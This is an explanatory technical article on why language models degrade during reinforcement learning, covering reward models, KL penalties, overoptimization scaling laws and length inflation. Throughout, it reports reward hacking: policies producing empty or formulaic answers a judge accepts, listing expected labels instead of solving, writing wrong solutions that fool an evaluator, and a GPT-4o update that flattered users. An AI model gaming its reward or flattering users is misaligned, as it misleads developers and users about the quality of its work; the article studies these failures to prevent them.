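# Policy collapse in language models trained on imperfect rewards: length, entropy and language drift

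## How models are trained on rewards, and what counts as collapse

Policy collapse is a rapid and lasting degeneration of a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities so that the model's responses earn a higher score. Developers apply it after a model has learned from a large body of text, to make the model more helpful or better at mathematics and programming. Sometimes, within a few dozen updates, answers shrink to a few words or run on to the length limit, the wording becomes formulaic or turns into nonsense, or the language drifts until people cannot read it. The score is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and some of these failures result from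 its flaws, while others would happen even with a perfect score.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round of training the policy generates responses, or rollouts, to a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, the reward. The training algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than expected. It then changes the network's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of that change in one line, here with x for the prompt and y for the response:

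change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Moving the weights in the direction of ∇ log π(y | x) makes the response more likely. A is the advantage, and the update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The updated policy then generates the next batch of its own training data. A response that is never sampled earns no reward, while one that has become more likely is sampled more often and can gain probability again.

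The two standard algorithms differ mainly in how they work out the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to predict at each token the reward still to come, and it subtracts that prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

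A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight rollouts for a mathematics problem are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If only one earns a 1, its advantage is +2.65, even if the check accepted it by mistake. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the check accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks.

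Both algorithms commonly take up to four gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. To correct for this they use the importance ratio ρ, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For each token they maximize

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the band around 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. Standard GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage and averages the expression over the length of the response, a detail that later turns out to affect how long the answers become.

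### Where the reward comes from

Training maximizes a score, called the proxy reward, that stands in for the quality developers want, called the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two on a given response the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training makes a model more likely to produce responses that gain proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. How this can happen depends on where the score comes from.

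A learned reward is the output of a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people or other judges prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of the method on language models. People picked the best of several candidate texts, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained against the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed a simpler alternative, describes this two-stage procedure as complex and often unstable. Human preference data is also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which human annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model's training data covers almost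 none of them. As the policy changes during training, its responses move further from the ones the reward model learned from (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*), and the scores become extrapolations.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a key or a program passes its tests. These checks can wrongly reject or accept answers, although many developers took them to be hard to cheat. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a mathematics checker were correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Tests for code tend to accept wrong answers instead. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed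 the tests. Some developers use a second language model as the checker, which brings back the weakness of learned rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found such checkers more accurate than fixed rules on a static set of answers but easier to hack in training. Even a flawless check of the final answer does not assess the reasoning that led to it.

An intrinsic reward is computed from the policy's own outputs, so it needs neither people nor an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into those based on certainty, such as the probability the policy assigns to its own response, and those based on agreement. In the most common agreement reward, a rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the majority answer among all the rollouts for that prompt. These rewards can be accurate even when most majority answers are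 wrong. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right, because wrong answers vary and seldom match a wrong majority, so most of them correctly earn nothing. Training on agreement removes this variation, and the protection it gives against wrong rewards is lost.

### The penalty for moving away

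Suppose training maximized the average reward and nothing else. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a handful of them if several tie. The usual counterweight is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

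E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat, so a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has 2.3β subtracted from its reward.

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, take the derivative with respect to the probability of each response, add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

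r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the old policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. The form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

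A case with two responses shows what β does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, observe that Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, which leaves

log(π(B) / π(A)) = log(π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A)) / β

Let the reference policy give response A with probability 0.8 and response B with probability 0.2, and let B score 0.1 more than A. The optimal policy is then:

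| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.351 | 0.649 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

The preference flips from A to B at β ≈ 0.07, and by β = 0.01 the model almost never produces A. Little is lost if B is in fact better by 0.1, but if that difference is a slight error in the reward, a small β makes the model almost certain to produce the worse response. Values used in practice can be smaller still. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

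Some papers nonetheless credit the penalty with preventing collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps some probability on every response that the reference allows. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, A appears in about one rollout in 5,500, so a training run that samples eight rollouts per prompt will almost never sample it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately describes the penalty as a force that merely opposes the pull of the reward and needs careful tuning.

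Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards high proxy reward. In the formula, it is 1/β. But real runs stop well short of the optimum, and Lambert notes that many training programs for reasoning models now switch off the KL penalty. With β at zero, only the clipping, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the pressure. Of the several ways to measure pressure, the one that applies most widely across training setups is the distance the policy has moved, shown in the right-hand column of the table. Studies of overoptimization, which is training past the point where more proxy reward brings less true reward, commonly plot both rewards against this distance.

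### Entropy

KL divergence measures how far the policy has gone and leaves open in which direction. A policy that has settled on one stock phrase and a policy that emits random tokens may both be many nats from the reference. Next-token entropy tells them apart. For a distribution with probabilities p_j over the next token, it is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046, or 0.11 nats. If each has probability one third, the entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, here 1.1 and 3. Experimenters average the entropy over all positions in a batch of rollouts and plot it against training steps. A fall towards zero means that the policy nearly always puts almost all its probability on one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000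 tokens, the maximum is 11.5 nats, where all tokens are equally likely and the text is noise.

### What counts as collapse

Many papers use the word "collapse" without saying how severe or how fast the decline must be. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that a program can apply to a training log. A run collapses at step t if the reward falls below half its value at t within the next 50 gradient steps and then stays below that level for at least 10 consecutive steps. For example, a run with a reward of 0.6 at step 200 would qualify if its reward dropped below 0.3 by step 250 and stayed there for at least 10 steps. By this test, the paper's runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, collapsed at around step 160 on a question-answering task and step 200 on a set of mathematics problems. Runs with Google's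 Gemma3-4B collapsed at about steps 360 and 600 on two mathematics sets. The runs took four gradient steps per batch of rollouts, so the 50-step window covers about a dozen batches.

The definition correctly excludes brief dips, but it also excludes slow declines. Its larger limitation is that it depends only on the reward. A policy that has learned to satisfy a faulty check every time keeps a high reward, so it never meets the definition of collapse, however poor its answers. When the reward may be faulty, researchers need to apply the same rule to an independent measure, such as accuracy on held-out problems with trusted answers.

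That limitation matters because the literature uses "collapse" for three different things. In one, the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority agreement and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. At first the two models performed similarly on three sets of competition mathematics problems, with the majority-trained model sometimes ahead. Then its accuracy fell while the agreement reward kept rising. Tuning the batch size, sampling temperature, KL penalty and number of rollouts delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed at around 1,000 steps. The closed-form optimum explains the decline, because a reward of 1 for the majority answer multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, an answer with a 40% share therefore moves toward 64%, whether or not it is right, and the next vote is taken from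 the updated model.

Proxy reward and true quality can also fall together. In the mathematics runs of YSS and colleagues, a response received a reward of 1 only if it followed the required format and its final answer matched the key exactly. Such a reward leaves little to exploit, and when it crashed, the policy had lost the ability to give correct answers in the required format. Some of the loss might be in the format alone, since a sound solution without its answer line also scores zero. Next-token entropy rose sharply during the crash. Because the proxy reward fell too, the crash cannot be reward hacking, and the optimizer is the suspected cause.

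The third use of "collapse", often as "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse", refers to outputs that lose variety while their quality holds. Korbak and colleagues stress that this can happen even with a faultless reward, because a pure reward maximizer will produce only the best response if there is a single best one. GX-Chen and colleagues extend the point to the penalized objective. At its optimum, correct answers that all earn 1 keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, so if the reference wrote one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy does the same at any β. Training may well reduce variety further than this optimum does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network usually can't represent the ideal policy, which is the reference with its invalid answers filtered out, and that training with a small β instead drifts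 towards policies concentrated on ever fewer valid answers. Average scores can hide this loss. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey pooled three models trained on self-generated rewards and found that 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolved and 0.7% went the other way, while the chance of a single attempt succeeding stayed flat or rose.

How fluent a model's text is therefore says little about whether the model is hacking its reward. Strange text and hacking do sometimes occur together. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses that the judge accepted. In another case, 94% of outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as the opening of a sound solution. Examples of hacking with readable output are at least as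 easy to find. Models trained on logic puzzles learned to list the expected label for each example instead of working out the rule, and the checker passed these answers. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the source article. Their summaries read well and pleased the human labelers, who may have been relying on simple rules of thumb. Wang and colleagues even say that hacking in large models rarely looks like a total breakdown of the task. The mathematics runs of YSS and colleagues, by contrast, broke down without any hacking. The reward curve distinguishes them from the runs that produced empty answers, because their reward fell instead of rising.

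## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

Training a language model against a learned reward usually improves it at first and then makes it worse. The reward model's scores match human preferences fairly well on responses like those it learned from, but training the policy gradually moves its responses away from these.

Optimization also favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error. A high score then usually reflects both high quality and overrating. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate how much comes from each when quality and error are normally distributed. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, a response that scores 10 points above average is on average 8 points better, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. With errors of this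 kind, true quality rises less than the score, but a higher score still means a better response on average.

True quality falls only if the reward model's error depends on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model learns to reward length. It keeps doing so well past the point where extra text helps, because the data has no examples of longer answers being worse. Longer answers score higher, so training pushes the policy toward lengths where the scores are wrong.

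*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy also scores well on new prompts as long as the same reward model does the scoring. A held-out test set therefore helps detect overoptimization only if someone scores the responses in a different way.

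### The scaling law of 2022

Human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. For comparison, they also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy's weights stay fixed and the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n responses.

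The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score's gain under reinforcement learning fitted the formula

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

It fitted d(a − bd) under best-of-n sampling, with other values of a and b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

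The curve's slope is a − b − b ln d. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the slope is zero when ln d = 1, so the gain peaks at d = 2.72. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = 2, at d = 7.39.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

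Between 4 and 16 nats the policy moves a long way with almost no change in quality, but a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold score from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the policy mattered much less than the size of the reward model. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

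Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, as ending the run early would have done. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

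The experiment's gold model is a network, so the study leaves out errors that arise when human labels don't reflect what people want. KL divergence is also not an equally good measure of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

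The same pattern has appeared in a widely used product. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, then withdrew it three days later. The training had used a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other training signals. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers remarked that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. The model's prose stayed fluent, so the form of its answers would not have revealed the problem.

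### How far the data allows a policy to go

More comparison data helped in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can gain more than

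σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two limits on how much average quality can improve. The first is that moving K nats away from the starting distribution can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of which responses are good. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of m normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data can't guide the policy to better responses, so K should grow with the logarithm of M.

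Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. If p is 1, five hundred times as much data therefore justifies about twice the KL budget and yields 40% more improvement.

The experiments covered this same range. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence against it is weak. The logarithmic pattern also held when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

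These results support the law for the height of the peak. The advice on the KL budget rests more on the theory, and nobody has yet tested it in a reinforcement learning run, where KL accumulates much faster. The theory can explain a plateau in true quality but not a decline, because its proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder can never lower the true average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw requires a reward model that is systematically wrong about some responses and gives no measure of its uncertainty.

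### When the penalty gives no protection

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty at least kept the policy close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that staying close may not be enough. The argument concerns the tail of the reward distribution, which describes how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

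Suppose the reference policy's responses earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A new policy behaves exactly like the reference except that it gives a response scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred. That raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The same gain is available from rarer and more extreme responses, and the KL cost then falls:

| Reward threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
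|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |

KL multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by how often the policy uses the response. In the second row, the policy uses it a hundred times less often, while the logarithm grows only from 16 to 25. Raising the threshold therefore lets a policy reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. This fails with a light tail. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, both rows would have a KL of about 10 nats.

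The policy writes the same responses as before at least 99% of the time, so if the extreme rewards are errors, its true quality stays at about the reference level while its proxy reward soars. The theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The result for true quality also requires quality to have a light tail, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. In Kwa and colleagues' positive result, which does require independence, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality both have light tails and quality has no upper limit.

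The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. An extreme response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ will not turn up in a sample of eight rollouts. Strictly speaking, real reward models can't have heavy tails, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts and one of them has the highest score. The practical question is whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats and raised its reward by less than 0.03.

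However, the penalty can fail even when errors have light tails, because in practice the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exact except for responses within one unit of average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. This reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores 8 is nearly always a middling one with an error of about four standard deviations, because responses that are truly 8 units above average are far rarer. Even as scores keep rising, true quality stays within about one unit of the average. Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

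One possible repair is to measure distance with Rényi divergence instead of KL, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, so a single enormous ratio dominates it. The last column of the table shows that the more extreme policy now has the larger divergence. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence to a fixed value keeps the reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ) for any positive θ. In their experiments, including deliberate attacks on the reward model, the proxy and gold rewards stayed closer together than under KL. Bounding the reward is simpler and also removes the heavy tail, but it discards information if some responses really are far better than others.

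### Three recent training runs

A bounded reward can fail just as badly if it measures the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions. In place of a reward model, they used a hand-written score that added up citations, legal jargon and length. A reward model that had learned to associate these features with good legal writing would create the same incentive. The score could not exceed 6, and training included a KL penalty with β = 0.02. Over 476 steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

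The average true reward stayed flat while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses at about chance level and a model that never answers both average close to zero. By the second half of training, responses nearly filled the 256-token limit, which left no room for the final answer line. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The study used one model and one random seed.

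The damage began early, between steps 15 and 45, when accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. GRPO software usually reports KL per token, so the KL per response may have been nearer one nat. Even so, an alarm set at the KL distances in the 2022 study would not have gone off.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies failures by whether the learned reward and a separate helpfulness rating rise or fall. Abahana trained small policies, about the size of GPT-2, with PPO at several penalty strengths, and had two commercial language models rate the responses for helpfulness. He then compared successive checkpoints' responses to each prompt. He called it reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the main judge's rating fell, and optimization collapse if both fell. In one case of reward hacking, the earlier checkpoint recommended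 real tax software and the later one invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Hacking was most common without a penalty, at 37 of 256 comparisons, or 14.5%. A stronger penalty did not reliably reduce it. The share was 7.4% at β = 0.001 and 0.8% at both 0.005 and 0.01, but 9.4% at 0.03. Subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the share in the unpenalized runs to about 11%, though the difference could be due to chance.

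The classification is useful because it separates hacking from collapse, which need different fixes, but its counts should be treated with caution. Across all 1,920 comparisons, there were 127 cases of hacking, 99 of collapse, 100 in which both scores rose, and 122 in which the reward fell while the judge's rating rose. These four counts are nearly equal, as they would be if the two scores rose and fell independently. Many of the cases labeled as hacking may be noise, especially since the method counts changes of any size. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of hacking cases fell from 127 to 86.

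At a larger scale, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia kept its training from collapsing. The early runs trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model against a reward model of the same size. The paper reports the best checkpoint before each collapse and its score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness. The style-controlled score corrects for features such as length and formatting.

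| Setup (all with a KL penalty of 0.001) | Step | ArenaHard | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens in the batch | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Reward shaping here means standardizing the rewards within each group of responses and passing them through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. Together the two changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Over the last 400 steps, the plain score rose by two points but the style-controlled score fell by almost one, so the extra training seems to have improved style more than substance. Consistent with this, Wang, Lee and colleagues found that the small reward model encouraged longer outputs. They recommend the KL penalty when a run collapses early, but all three runs had one,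 so the table can't show how much it contributed.

When the team used a better reward model, with 72 billion parameters, to train a different 8-billion-parameter policy, training was stable without any KL penalty or shaping, and the results were slightly better than with them. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often caused instability or collapse, so the team took its prompts from that data. Both findings fit the account of overoptimization as a problem of extrapolation, and they suggest that developers gain more from improving the reward model than from restraining the policy.

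### What a smooth law leaves unexplained

The formula of Gao and colleagues gives a curve of the same shape for any a and b. If u is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gain is u(1 − ln u) times the peak gain. In their runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose quality peaks at step 200 should therefore lose half its peak gain by about step 430 and all of it by step 544. The collapses described in the previous section were much faster, with the reward halving within 50 steps.

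Some of this gap may come from averaging. The law describes the mean over many prompts, and if each prompt fails abruptly at a different time, the mean still declines smoothly. In Abahana's data, three of twelve training setups showed no hacking in their averages although individual prompts did. The law also relates quality to distance but doesn't predict how fast the policy moves. If the policy moves ten nats in twenty steps, a decline that is gradual over distance is abrupt over training steps.

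A policy can also find an exploit that works on nearly every prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a second language model, the evaluator, which answered questions about each solution. Accuracy improved at first but dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop. Gao and colleagues had warned that their law might fail abruptly in this way with stronger policies, since theirs were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

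The Nvidia runs point to a cause outside the reward model. The run lasted 200 steps longer after a change to how the loss was averaged, which did not affect any scores. Adding the tanh function, which changes the gaps between rewards but not the ranking of responses within a group, coincided with another 400 steps. The larger reward model did not need these changes, so faults in the reward model did make the runs fragile, but when they broke down depended on how the optimizer turned scores into updates.

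## Response length: why answers shrink or run on

Length is the easiest property of a response to measure, and training can make responses too long or too short. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model filled its 256-token limit and left no room for an answer, and some policies in Gupta and Joshi's survey ended up writing nothing. The cause may be the reward, the loss function that turns rewards into weight updates, or the problems the policy trains on.

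### Rewards that favor long answers

Researchers noticed early that training on human preferences made answers longer, but most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training came from length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in the dialogues.

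To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On the general questions, only 2% of the gain in reward occurred within bands, and the other 98% came from answers moving to longer bands. The within-band share was 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

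They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends on nothing but length:

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156, 250 and 120 tokens. Language models acting as judges compared each policy's answers with those of the model before training:

| Data | Wins with the reward model | Wins with the length formula | Wins for the longest of eight untrained samples |
|---|---|---|---|
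| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges' own preference for long answers can explain at most part of this result. On the general questions, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the policy trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The KL penalty seems to matter, since without it the formula's win rate on dialogue fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with fuller description. Even so, three reward models added almost nothing to a one-line formula.

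The length bias was much weaker in the preference data than in the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of the general pairs, 60% of the technical pairs and 63% of the dialogue pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Most pairs were hard to learn from, and in most of the few on which the reward models became confident, the longer answer was the preferred one. In most of their confident mistakes, the models wrongly scored the longer answer higher. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on the general questions but left a reward model that was right only 53% of the time. Balancing worked well on the technical questions, where the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and its answers beat the standard policy's 57% of the time.

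A much newer reward model produced the same growth. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained chat models with GRPO and compared the results with those of their own method, GR³:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
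| | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

With standard GRPO, answers at least doubled in length. The smaller model scored much higher on Arena-Hard but lower on AlpacaEval, another test of chat quality, so using Arena-Hard alone would have hidden the decline. GR³ scored as well or better on both tests with answers close to their original length, so the extra text was not what made the answers better.

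GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward / (1 + 0.33 · length / average length in the group)

The reward is divided by 1.33 for a response of average length and by 1.66 for one twice as long. The longer response therefore needs a reward about 25% higher before the division to end up with the same score.

### Penalties that make answers too short

The more common remedy subtracts a penalty λ · length from the reward, and it can cause the opposite failure. If every rollout in a group is wrong and earns 0, the rewards differ only in their length penalties. GRPO standardizes rewards within the group, which cancels λ, so the shortest wrong answer gets a full-sized positive advantage however small the penalty is. Li and colleagues found that training with a subtracted penalty quickly shortened the responses and lowered the task reward at every λ they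 tried. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length factor, a reward of 0 stays 0 at any length, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. Singhal and colleagues had found a related problem with PPO, where penalizing length often stopped the reward from rising at all.

Some rewards favor brevity less openly. A reward based on the model's own confidence, for example, can favor short or repetitive text.

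### When length and reward fall together

Answers can also shrink when nothing in the reward favors brevity. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure in PPO runs with a learned reward and a KL penalty. The models suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence. Average length fell and the reward dropped sharply, which rules out reward hacking.

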